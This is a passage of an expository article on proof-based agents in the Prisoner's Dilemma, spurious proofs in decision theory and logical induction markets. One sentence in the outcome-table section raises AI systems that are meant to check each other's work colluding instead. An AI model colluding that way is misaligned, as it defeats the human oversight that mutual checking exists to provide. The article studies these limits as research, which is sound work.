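4. **Using the assumption.** A proof of p(k) within f(k) symbols makes p(k) true. So if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k). This is equivalent to ψ(k), so we have proved ψ(k) for all large k, again with a single proof of fixed length.
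5. **The threshold.** Applying this proof to a particular k adds about log k symbols, and for large k the total is less than g(k). So ψ(k) really does have a proof of at most g(k) symbols, and p(k) follows. K is a number beyond which all these comparisons of length hold.

The system can carry out every step itself, so it proves p(k) for all k > K. ψ(k) refers to its own provability just once, so there is no endless chain of proofs about proofs. The proofs are short because one argument covers all k, and applying it to a particular k adds only about log k symbols.

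Critch and colleagues find this proof somewhat unsatisfying because the meaning of ψ is hard to relate to the agents. They conjecture that there is a more direct proof, in which the entire proof refers to itself: "This is a proof of C, so C has a proof, so C."

### Two copies of FairBot(k)

We can now apply the theorem with f(k) = k and p(k) as "FairBot(k) cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, the search finds it and FairBot(k) cooperates. The system can prove this from the code. The growth condition holds as long as E is at most a polynomial, because k outgrows any power of log k. So for every k above some threshold, the two copies cooperate and each player gets 2.

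The copies also form a program equilibrium. FairBot(k) never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, so a player who switches to another program can't get 3. That player gets at most 2, as before.

In a sound proof system, no program can defect while FairBot(k) cooperates with it. A program that found the proof that its opponent cooperates, then defected to get 3, would not be FairBot(k). Its opponent would read this different program and find no proof that it cooperates. Critch imagines the two programs on computers in separate rooms, printing their answers at the same moment. Causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes, seems to favour printing D here because neither printout affects the other.

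Programs that make random choices can also cooperate. Critch and colleagues describe an agent that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. For large k and q of at least one half, two copies of this agent both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. With q = 0.99, the probability that both cooperate is at least 98%.

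### Opponents with different code

CliqueBot stops cooperating when someone adds a comment to one copy. Critch shows that agents that search for proofs can cooperate even if their code is quite different, as long as both are G-fair. An agent with parameter k is G-fair if the system proves that the agent cooperates whenever some proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols shows that the opponent cooperates with it, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's program. The limit includes G(ℓ) because a proof about a long program may have to quote it.

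If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair agents cooperate once both their parameters exceed some threshold. For example, when E(n) is proportional to n, G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is enough. The agents can have different parameters and be written in different programming languages. FairBot(k) is G-fair if we add the allowance to its budget.

The proof applies bounded Löb's theorem to the statement "the two agents cooperate whenever both their parameters exceed k". If this statement had a short proof, substituting two particular parameters would give a slightly longer proof that each agent cooperates with the other. That proof would fit within both agents' length limits, so both would cooperate. A short proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and so, by the theorem, the statement is true for large k.

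CIMCIC(k) requires a weaker proof than FairBot(k) does. It cooperates if it finds a proof that, if it cooperates, its opponent does too. Critch and colleagues prove that for large k, two copies of CIMCIC(k) cooperate, even though each is willing to cooperate only if the other will, and that CIMCIC(k) and FairBot(k) also cooperate with each other.

They suggest that institutions could do something similar. Suppose two organisations each have a policy of cooperating once they know the other will, and each has inspected the other's policies and staff. They could then sign a document predicting that both will cooperate. The prediction would lead each to cooperate under its own policy, though the document would not be a contract or enforce anything. This is a looser use of the theorem, since organisations don't search for proofs in a formal system. Barasz and colleagues write that applying their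 own results to governments or corporations would not be straightforward.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious fault, because many things in the world act like CooperateBot without predicting anything about us. Their deliberately silly example is a cold virus, which "cooperates" with its host by not mutating into something worse, yet nobody feels obliged to help it spread in return.

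They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with a copy of itself, and no opponent can exploit it.

Barasz and colleagues prove that some test like the one with DefectBot is necessary. Suppose an agent X acts only on what PA proves about the opponent's action against X. If PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. FairBot and CooperateBot then look the same to X, so X cooperates with both. To tell them apart, X has to consider how they treat some other program.

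Critch and colleagues asked whether a bounded version of PrudentBot exists. Duclaux and colleagues built one that runs both of its proof searches in the same proof system, with budget k. To cooperate with FairBot(k), this PrudentBot must prove that FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot. That proof requires a failure certificate like the one FairBot(k) needs to cooperate with DBot. If such certificates don't fit within the budget, this PrudentBot defects against all fourteen programs in their comparison, including its own copy.

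A version that keeps the original's two proof systems avoids this problem. PA+1 has short proofs that searches in PA fail, so it can quickly prove that FairBot(k) and PrudentBot(k) both defect against DefectBot. The searches for these PA+1 proofs succeed, so PA can verify their results with proofs of modest length. The statement that PrudentBot(k) and its opponent cooperate is then self-fulfilling in PA, and bounded Löb's theorem applies as before.

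### Self-fulfilling defection

CUPOD(k) cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. For large k, two copies of CUPOD(k) defect against each other. Many readers of Critch and colleagues had expected it to achieve mutual cooperation more easily than FairBot(k), because it appears nicer and never defects against a cooperator.

The proof is the same as for FairBot(k), except that p(k) is "CUPOD(k) defects against its copy". A proof of p(k) within k symbols would make CUPOD(k) defect, and so make p(k) true. It follows that for large k, p(k) is true and both copies defect, getting 1 each. With a tiny budget they would find no proof, cooperate and get 2 each, so the extra reasoning makes both worse off.

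FairBot(k) defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, while CUPOD(k) cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues conclude that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first move from policies like CUPOD's to policies like FairBot's.

Self-fulfilling proofs are easy to overlook. Critch and colleagues missed one when analyzing DIMCID(k), an agent meant to defend itself against exploitation. DIMCID(k) defects if it finds a proof of "if DIMCID(k) cooperates, the opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. They gave mutual cooperation as the outcome against CooperateBot, which seems obvious because CooperateBot never defects.

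Duclaux and colleagues prove that for large k, DIMCID(k) defects against every program, including CooperateBot. In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. A proof that DIMCID(k) defects can therefore be extended by a few symbols into a proof of the sentence DIMCID(k) searches for, whatever the opponent does. Finding that proof would make DIMCID(k) defect, so by bounded Löb's theorem it does defect for large k. The same property of "if" causes problems for agents that choose by proving what each action would lead to.

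### FairBot(k) against CUPOD(k)

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when FairBot(k) meets CUPOD(k), FairBot(k) defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. Neither action appears to be self-fulfilling, so bounded Löb's theorem doesn't help.

Critch and colleagues pointed out a gap in a natural symmetry argument that FairBot(k) defects against CUPOD(k) while CUPOD(k) cooperates. Swapping the letters C and D everywhere in FairBot(k) gives CUPOD(k), and vice versa. The swap should therefore produce the same match with the players reversed, which is possible only if the two programs take opposite actions. Since FairBot(k) can't cooperate with a defector, it would have to be the one that defects. But the swap doesn't change the proof checker, so a statement about C might have a shorter proof than the matching statement about D.

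Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by choosing a proof system that treats C and D alike. They added two symbols to PA, one for each action, and an axiom that one of the symbols is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Swapping the symbols throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. A program's ordinary code number would stay the same in the swap, so they constructed names for programs that the swap turns into the names of the mirror-image programs.

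In this system, FairBot(k) finds a proof that CUPOD(k) cooperates if and only if CUPOD(k) finds a proof that FairBot(k) defects. If both searches succeeded, CUPOD(k) would defect even though FairBot(k) had proved that CUPOD(k) cooperates. A sound system cannot prove a false statement, so both searches fail and both programs take their default actions. FairBot(k) defects and gets 3, while CUPOD(k) cooperates and gets 0.

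This holds for every k. Each program searches for a proof of a true statement, but neither statement has a proof short enough to find. As with AntiBot, a larger budget doesn't help, because it also changes the programs.

### The outcome table

Duclaux and colleagues examined 78 pairings, which include most of the agents in this section. The table below shows some of their results for large k, when all budgets are equal. PrudentBot(k), which they treat separately, is the version with one proof system. Each cell lists the left-hand program's action first. Where a cell has two outcomes, the first applies if the necessary failure certificates don't fit within the budget, and the second applies if they do.

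| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot(k) | CUPOD(k) | CupodTrollBot | PrudentBot(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot(k) | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C | D, C or C, C | D, D or C, C |
| CUPOD(k) | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D | D, D | C, D or D, D |
| CupodTrollBot | C, C | C, D | C, D or C, C | D, D | C, C | C, D |
| PrudentBot(k) | D, C | D, D | D, D or C, C | D, C or D, D | D, C | D, D or C, C |

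CupodTrollBot, which defects only against CUPOD(k), shows that the undecided cases lack a proof that a proof search fails. It cooperates with FairBot(k) because it searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD(k) and finds none. To cooperate in return, FairBot(k) needs a proof that this search fails.

Suppose FairBot(k) finds a proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates. The proof system has then proved that a certain false statement has no proof within k symbols. A contradiction would let the system prove that statement, so about (log k)² more symbols are enough to extend this to a proof that the system has no contradiction of length about k. Showing that the match ends in cooperation would therefore also answer the open question about short proofs of limited consistency.

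Nine of the 78 pairings are undecided, and all nine involve agents that cooperate only after finding a proof. Four involve FairBot(k), a third of its twelve pairings, and the other five involve CIMCIC(k).

Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. AI systems wrote most of the formalisation, which took about two months and has about 159,000 lines. About 96,000 of these concern the length of a proof that another proof exists, which is step 3 of the proof above. Lean rejects invalid steps whoever wrote them, so a reader mainly has to check that ten basic definitions mean what they are supposed to. For the nine undecided pairings, Lean verified how the outcome depends on the certificates.

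They also used the table to simulate populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. If failure certificates don't fit, all 1,000 random starting populations of eight of the programs ended in full cooperation, and FairBot(k) survived in every one. If the certificates do fit, 959 populations reached full cooperation and the rest were still defecting when the simulation ended. The exact figures depend on which programs are in the population.

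In another simulation, the programs received only a probability distribution over what the opponent might be. Each program cooperated if the total probability of the opponents it would normally cooperate with reached a threshold. With a threshold of 80%, full cooperation became an equilibrium only once the information removed 48% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. FairBot(k) loses its protection in this setting, because its actual opponent may be one of the less likely programs. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in these limits because mutual cooperation can be harmful, for instance when AI systems that should check each other's work collude instead.

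### How large k has to be

No one has calculated the proof-length limit k at which two copies of FairBot(k) start to cooperate. Bounded Löb's theorem guarantees that such a limit exists, but finding it requires knowing the exact lengths of all the proofs involved.

Duclaux and colleagues proved a bound of about n¹⁶ for E(n), and with this bound the argument requires k to exceed roughly (log k)¹⁶. Even with all constants set to one and logarithms to base 2, this holds for every k only above about 3 × 10³². The true threshold may be far lower, because n¹⁶ is only an upper bound. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical proof systems. The condition would then be much easier to meet, and the threshold would depend mainly on the length of the fixed proofs in steps 1 and 4.

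Critch and colleagues would like a general theory that tracks proof lengths. A program already calculates the outcomes for the unlimited agents of Barasz and colleagues, and with such a theory it could also calculate the maximum proof length each agent needs. Until then, a designer can't tell from "for large k" how large k must be. Some results hold without a threshold on k, including that FairBot(k) is never exploited and that it defects against CUPOD(k).

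### Whether anyone could run the search

FairBot(k)'s brute-force search is far too slow to run with a useful budget. Critch and colleagues reply that their theorems hold for any search order. If both programs start with the proof that they cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two such agents, using the search methods of existing proof software, could cooperate on an ordinary computer.

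Searching in a better order only helps when there is a proof to find. Against DefectBot, FairBot(k) would still have to go through every text before it could defect. A designer could make it give up after an hour instead, but bounded Löb's theorem would then need a stronger assumption. The proof system would have to prove that the agent finds the proof within an hour, not just that a short proof exists. Such a proof is easier if designers agree in advance on where to look first, though too specific an agreement would bring back some of CliqueBot's fragility. Critch and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between speed and flexibility.

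Duclaux and colleagues establish each outcome by proving what the programs do. They did not run the proof searches either, calling them computationally impractical. Programs that simulate each other can cooperate without searching for proofs.

### The choice of proof system

Some outcomes depend on details of the proof system that have nothing to do with the game. The proof that FairBot(k) defects against CUPOD(k) requires C and D to be interchangeable in the proof system. If they aren't, the two agents might both cooperate or both defect. Either outcome would again require one agent to find a failure certificate, a proof within its budget that the other agent's search fails.

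Cooperation between copies of FairBot(k) is less sensitive to assumptions about the proof system. Critch assumed a system that allows abbreviations within proofs, and Critch and colleagues also assumed that E(n) is proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues obtained the same result without either assumption.

Without limits on proof length, the two agents can use different proof systems. Barasz and colleagues show that they still cooperate if both accept everything that some common system proves and Löb's theorem holds in that common system. A FairBot that uses PA+1 therefore cooperates with one that uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, although the two systems contradict each other.

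However, the FairBot with the false axiom is no longer safe. If its opponent cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, this FairBot "proves" that the opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates, and the opponent defects.

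## Choosing by proving what each action would bring

FairBot(k) doesn't use payoffs to choose its action. Its designer decided in advance that it should cooperate if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and that rule might be useless in another game. A more general agent would read the code of its whole situation, work out what each action would lead to, and take the action with the best result.

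In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, both the agent and its situation are deterministic programs. The agent's program A outputs an action. The program U, for "universe", runs A and outputs the agent's payoff. If A has the text of both programs, it can search for proofs of statements of the form

A = a → U = u,

or "if I take action a, the payoff is u", and then take the action with the highest proved payoff.

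*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) applies this to Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves the box empty. A second box always contains $1,000, and the agent may take the first box or both. Here the prediction is always right, because U runs A once to fill the boxes and again to get A's choice. PA can prove from U's code that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

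An agent that changed only its final choice and held the prediction fixed would take both boxes and get $1,000. The agent that searches for proofs does better because it accounts for every place where U depends on its action, without being told where those places are. If U contains a copy of A written in different code, a proof can establish that the two always give the same output.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should choose the best overall policy for responding to observations, instead of choosing an action after each observation. Most of the examples below involve no observations, so choosing a policy just means choosing an action.

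### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and U pays whatever the agent takes. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that gets this wrong. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five, the payoff is x, and if I take the ten, the payoff is y", where x is greater than y. It takes the five if it finds such a proof and the ten otherwise.

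This looks safe because the five never pays more than the ten. But let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five, the payoff is 5, and if it takes the ten, the payoff is 0", and let k be the agent's proof budget.

1. Suppose P has a proof of at most k symbols. The search then finds this proof or another one that favours the five, so the agent takes the five.
2. U pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
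3. The agent doesn't take the ten, so the second half of P is true too, simply because its "if" part is false.
4. So if P has a proof of at most k symbols, P is true. PA can prove this from the code of A and U.
5. By bounded Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves P itself, provided that k is large enough.
6. PA is sound, so P is true. If the agent took the ten, it would get 10 and P would be false. The agent therefore takes the five.

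Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof is valid and its conclusion is true, but the agent wrongly treats "if I take the ten, the payoff is 0" as a reason to leave the ten. That statement is true only because the agent leaves the ten. With a tiny budget, the agent would find no such proof and would take the ten. More reasoning therefore makes it worse off, as with two copies of CUPOD(k).

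### The order of the search

The agent above takes the ten by default and needs a proof only to take the five. A more even-handed agent would try to prove what payoff each action brings, then compare the payoffs. The proofs it finds first determine whether it chooses wrongly.

In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) works out exactly when it does for agents with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly answers whether any given program halts. With the oracle, an agent can tell whether a statement has a proof of any length, because a program that searches for a proof halts if and only if there is one. For each action, the agent goes through a list of possible payoffs and records the first one that PA proves the action would bring. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

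Suppose PA proved that the agent doesn't take the ten. For every amount, PA would then also prove that taking the ten pays that amount, so the agent would record whichever payoff comes first on its list for the ten. If that payoff is 0, and the list for the five starts with 5, the agent would record 5 for the five and take it. A proof that the agent doesn't take the ten would therefore be self-fulfilling, and by Löb's theorem one exists.

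This argument requires PA to prove which payoff the agent will record, not just that a certain proof exists. Benson-Tilsen therefore concludes that knowing its own search order is dangerous for such an agent. If the argument worked for every search order, one could swap the two bills and also prove that the agent takes the ten, a contradiction.

Benson-Tilsen's theorem gives the agent's choice for any set of lists. For the five-and-ten problem, with possible payoffs of 0, 5 and 10 and with ties going to the ten, it implies:

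| First payoff tested for the five | First payoff tested for the ten | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | the five |
| 10 | 0 | the five |
| 0 | 0 | the ten |
| 10 | 10 | the ten |

A designer who doesn't know the true payoffs can't rely on the lists in the third row, because they fail in other problems. Benson-Tilsen proves that the only search orders that guarantee the best action, whatever the payoffs are, are those in which every list starts with the highest possible payoff.

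*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives an algorithm that makes it easier to see why checking the best outcomes first helps. The agent looks for any action that provably leads to the best possible outcome, then for any that provably leads to the second best, and so on. It takes the first action it finds. If it finds a proof that action a yields u, it takes a, so the first part of "if I take a, the payoff is u" is true, and in a sound system the payoff is u. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent looks for a proof of a payoff of 10 before any other. At least one such proof exists, because taking the ten does yield 10. A spurious proof that taking the ten yields 0 can't mislead the agent, because it acts before it looks for payoffs of 0.

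### The chicken rule

Slepnev's agent avoids spurious proofs in another way, using a rule that Vladimir Nesov suggested and Slepnev calls "playing chicken with the universe". Before considering any payoffs, the agent checks for each action whether PA proves that it won't take that action. If PA does, the agent takes that action at once.

If PA is sound, the agent never finds such a proof. If it found a proof that it won't take the ten, it would take the ten, and PA would have proved something false.

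This also removes the spurious proofs about payoffs. PA can prove from U's code that taking the ten pays 10. If PA could also prove that taking the ten pays 0, it could prove that the agent doesn't take the ten, which we have just seen it can't. Each action therefore has only one provable payoff, so the order of the search no longer matters.

The rule is designed to make the agent contrary, like AntiBot, which can't predict its own action because it is contrary. That limitation is useful here because a spurious proof depends on showing that the agent won't take some action.

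But an observer who reasons in PA can't predict the agent either. If PA proved that the agent takes the ten, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take the five, and the agent would then take the five. This hurts the agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. PA never proves that an agent with the chicken rule cooperates, so a FairBot that uses PA always defects against it. An observer who also assumes that PA is sound can predict the agent, at least in simple problems.

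Benson-Tilsen objects that an agent with this rule seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge and may drop the rule if it can rewrite its own code. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. One could tell an agent to take any action to which it assigns zero probability, but in one framework this might only raise the probability to an infinitesimal.

The best-first search of Soares and Fallenstein doesn't always require this ignorance. PA can sometimes prove that their agent won't take a particular action, although they write that it never can. Suppose the agent first tests whether taking the ten pays 10. PA proves that it does, and also that the search will find this proof. PA therefore proves that the agent takes the ten and leaves the five. This is harmless because the agent acts before it could look for spurious proofs about the five.

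*From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) works through an example of this kind and shows how to study such agents without an oracle. It translates the agent and its universe into formulas of provability logic, in which □ means "it is provable that". If these formulas can express how the payoffs depend on the agent's action, an ordinary program can calculate what the oracle agent would do.

Even with an oracle, an agent can't always choose. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* points out that Slepnev's agent has to compare payoffs, which it may be unable to do if they can be arbitrary real numbers. The agent also needs a provable payoff for every action. If it can't find one for some action, Slepnev's procedure gives it no way to choose.

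### Proofs of limited length

An agent without an oracle has to stop searching for proofs eventually. An earlier version of proof-based choice limited the length of proofs, which Slepnev criticises as a "magic constant" because one can't derive the limit from the universe's code. The agent misses the ordinary proofs about payoffs if the limit is too low, and may find spurious ones if it is too high.

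An agent that tries short proofs first will find ordinary proofs before spurious ones if the ordinary proofs are shorter. They are shorter in the simple five-and-ten problem, because an agent can show from U's code in only a few steps that taking the ten yields 10, while a spurious proof has to go through Löb's theorem.

But suppose U performs a long calculation before it pays out 10. The ordinary proof has to follow the calculation, so it gets longer. The spurious proof stays about the same length, because it shows that the agent never takes the ten and can ignore what U would do in that case. If the calculation is long enough, the spurious proof becomes the shorter one, and the agent takes the five even though taking the ten would still pay 10.

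Slepnev (2012) shows in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* that the choice of proof can completely determine an agent's action. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. A separate program, Q, supplies a proof, which the agent checks. If the proof is valid and establishes that some action yields u and no other action yields more, the agent takes that action.

Let X be the statement "if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 5, and if it takes any other action, the payoff is at most 5". Q goes through all proofs until it finds a proof of X. If X has a proof, Q finds it, the agent takes action 1 and gets 5, and X is true. By Löb's theorem, X therefore has a proof. The proof is valid, but the agent that acts on it gets 5 dollars less than it could have.

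Q needn't be malicious to find a spurious proof first. Slepnev suggests that a designer might start the search with actions likely to have short proofs, which seems harmless but could have this effect. A good result is no evidence that the search is sound. If every action except action 1 yielded 0, the same spurious reasoning would lead the agent to the right action.

The chicken rule can work with limited proofs if the agent searches through longer proofs about its own action than about payoffs. Suppose it searches for payoffs in proofs of up to m symbols, and the ordinary proof that taking the ten yields 10 has n symbols. If there were also a spurious proof of up to m symbols that taking the ten yields 0, joining the two would prove, in slightly more than m + n symbols, that the agent doesn't take the ten. If the chicken rule covers proofs of that length, the agent would then take the ten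 and make the conclusion false, so no such spurious proof can exist in a sound system.

This version also makes the agent less opaque, because an opponent with a much larger budget can prove what the agent does. But the designer still has to know roughly how long the ordinary proofs are. If n is greater than m, the agent never learns what taking the ten pays.

A best-first search with a length limit has a similar weakness. Any payoff it finds is still real, but if the proof that taking the ten yields 10 exceeds the limit, the agent settles for a proof that taking the five yields 5. This is an ordinary failure that a higher limit can fix.

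### What "if I did this" means

All these agents treat "if I take action a, the payoff is u" as a material conditional, which is true whenever its first part is false or its second part is true. A deterministic agent takes only one action, so all such conditionals about its other actions are true, including, in Slepnev's example, that taking one would have made Santa appear. The agents therefore can't tell good reasons from absurd ones by which conditionals are true, and they rely instead on which ones PA can prove.

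Soares and Fallenstein doubt that this is the right way to analyse choice. They consider a program that always outputs Low in a problem where High pays 3, Med pays 2 and Low pays 1. PA proves that the program never outputs Med, so it also proves that if the program outputs Med, the payoff is 3. Their algorithm may therefore name Med as the program's best option, although High pays more. The algorithm doesn't make this mistake about itself, because it takes the action it names, which makes the "if" part of the conditional true. But a general account of what an agent could have achieved should work for other agents too. It should perhaps also explain why it makes little sense to ask what a rock with "Low" written on it would have got by choosing High.

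A defender of the method could reply that spurious conditionals all follow from a proof that the agent won't take some action, so keeping such proofs out is enough. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case where the lengths of proofs fail to separate genuine conditionals from spurious ones, contrary to a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant. In this case, action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

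PA is consistent, so action 1 seems clearly better. But PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 0:

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 10", and therefore also "if the agent takes action 1, PA is consistent".
2. PA also proves that the agent takes action 1, because the agent does so after a successful search, and PA can verify a successful search.
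3. PA therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent system does that, so the payoff is 0.

The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. PA has no proof of any length that the agent won't take action 1, because PA would have to prove that a search in PA fails. The misleading conditional therefore doesn't come from such a proof, and the chicken rule doesn't remove it. With the rule, PA can prove, again by Löb's theorem, that the agent would take action 1 only after finding a proof that it won't. PA would then be inconsistent, and action 1 would give 0.

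An agent that uses PA+1 would take action 1 and get 10, because PA+1 proves that PA is consistent. That agent would have the same trouble if the payoff depended on the consistency of PA+1 instead.

In its proof, the agent in this example treats action 1 as evidence that PA is inconsistent, although its choice has no effect on PA's consistency. Replacing the material conditional with a conditional probability can lead to the same mistake. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly, because a damaged agent would do many other things wrong. If this is its only reason to go left, it has confused what going right would indicate with what it would cause. If the agent is certain to go left, the probability of any outcome given that it goes right is 0/0, which is undefined.

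An agent could also ask what would happen if it were replaced by a different program that takes the other action. Benson-Tilsen notes that this gives correct answers if the payoff depends only on the action. He still studies conditionals about the agent itself, because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by reasoning.

Soares and Fallenstein also consider drawing a graph of everything that depends on the agent's algorithm, then changing the algorithm's output and tracing the effects. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, this would change both players' actions together. But nobody knows how to draw such a graph in general. One would have to recognise the same algorithm written in another programming language, and decide what should happen to programs that only partly resemble it.

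*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that an agent ask which output of its own decision function would yield the best outcome. This requires supposing that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate the probabilities of outcomes under such a supposition, and notes that they list this as the main open question.

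Even an agent with the right conditionals can do badly against an opponent that exploits its predictions. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Slepnev's in which a human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human can't simulate the agent but knows that it predicts well, so the human writes 9. The agent correctly proves that writing 1 earns it $1 and that any higher number earns it nothing, so it writes 1. Like the driver who always goes straight, the human gains by leaving the better predictor only one sensible reply.

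The five-and-ten problem has several solutions for agents that can find the relevant proofs, but these don't provide a general way to reason about what would happen if an agent took a given action. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant still listed a major open problem: how an agent should reason about taking one action when it can prove that it will take another. They point out that people handle this easily. Someone who is sure to take the ten may have absurd beliefs about what taking the five would mean, such as "I'd have to be blind", but these do no harm as long as the five still looks worse. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that it may help to understand reasoning under logical uncertainty, where an agent knows a program's code but doesn't yet know its output.

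## Probabilities for what an agent cannot yet prove

FairBot(k) treats all failed searches alike. As Levine points out, it either finds the required proof within its budget or it doesn't. But an agent that can prove neither "the opponent cooperates" nor "the opponent defects" may still have good reason to think one of them much more likely. To act on that, it needs a sound way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

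### Why ordinary probability leaves no room for doubt

Thinking alone can reduce logical uncertainty, whereas someone who is unsure how a coin landed has to look at it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who knows that a computer is calculating whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, but hasn't worked out the answer.

Probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let B be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose it is true. Any statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies B. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain of B, even if they have never calculated the digit. If B is false, they must be certain that it is false.

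Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 applying the law only to implications that someone has already proved. This allows an agent to doubt what hasn't been proved, but it doesn't determine what probabilities the agent should assign before a proof is found.

The standard argument for the laws of probability is that anyone whose probabilities break them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the person considers fair but that together lose money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who has calculated the answer to a mathematical question can also take money from anyone who hasn't, so avoiding every such loss would require knowing all mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken this requirement so that a reasoner has to withstand only bookmakers whose computing time is limited.

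### A market in sentences

On each day n = 1, 2, 3, …, the reasoner gives every sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. A deductive process publishes more theorems over time. For example, on day n it might publish every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

A trader is a program that outputs, each day, how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell at that day's prices. It is efficiently computable if it produces its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Its orders may depend on the prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price can't make it jump from buying to selling.

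A trader's holdings on day n have a value under each way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day. Until the deductive process published the theorem, the trader would risk a limited sum. After that, it would gain 50 cents a day, so a logical inductor can't keep this price.

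Traders can also profit from sentences that PA never proves or refutes. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but doesn't settle either sentence alone. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once "φ or ψ" has been proved, every remaining assignment of truth values makes at least one of the two sentences true. At $1 per share of a true sentence, the shares are then worth at least $10.

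Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their construction starts with a single trader and a market maker that can read the trader's program. The market maker looks for prices at which the trader would place no orders, except perhaps to buy at $1 or sell at $0, where it cannot gain. To show that such prices exist, the proof uses a rule that raises the price of any sentence the trader would buy and lowers the price of any it would sell. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. The market maker tries lists of rational prices until it finds one close enough to such a set that the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, which limits its total gain over all days to $1.

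The algorithm takes more efficient traders into account each day, limits each to a budget, and combines their orders into those of a single trading firm. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm could too. The market maker sets prices that the firm cannot exploit, so no efficient trader can exploit them either.

### Being right before the proof arrives

The price of each sentence converges as the days pass, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. Theorems end up at 1 and refutable sentences at 0. That alone is easy to achieve for these sentences, because a reasoner could price everything at 0 and raise each theorem to 1 when someone proves it. Logical inductors also get many theorems right much earlier:

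*If a program can write down φₙ in time polynomial in n, and every φₙ is a theorem, then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1.*

The price of φₙ must still rise, even though its proof may be far longer than any the deductive process has reached by day n. A trader could buy a share of φₙ on a day when it costs less than 1 − ε, wait for the deductive process to publish φₙ, and then look for the next such day. It would never have more than a dollar at stake and would gain at least ε each time, so it would exploit the market if the price were that low on infinitely many days.

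When no efficient method finds a pattern, the price approaches the observed frequency. If the digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

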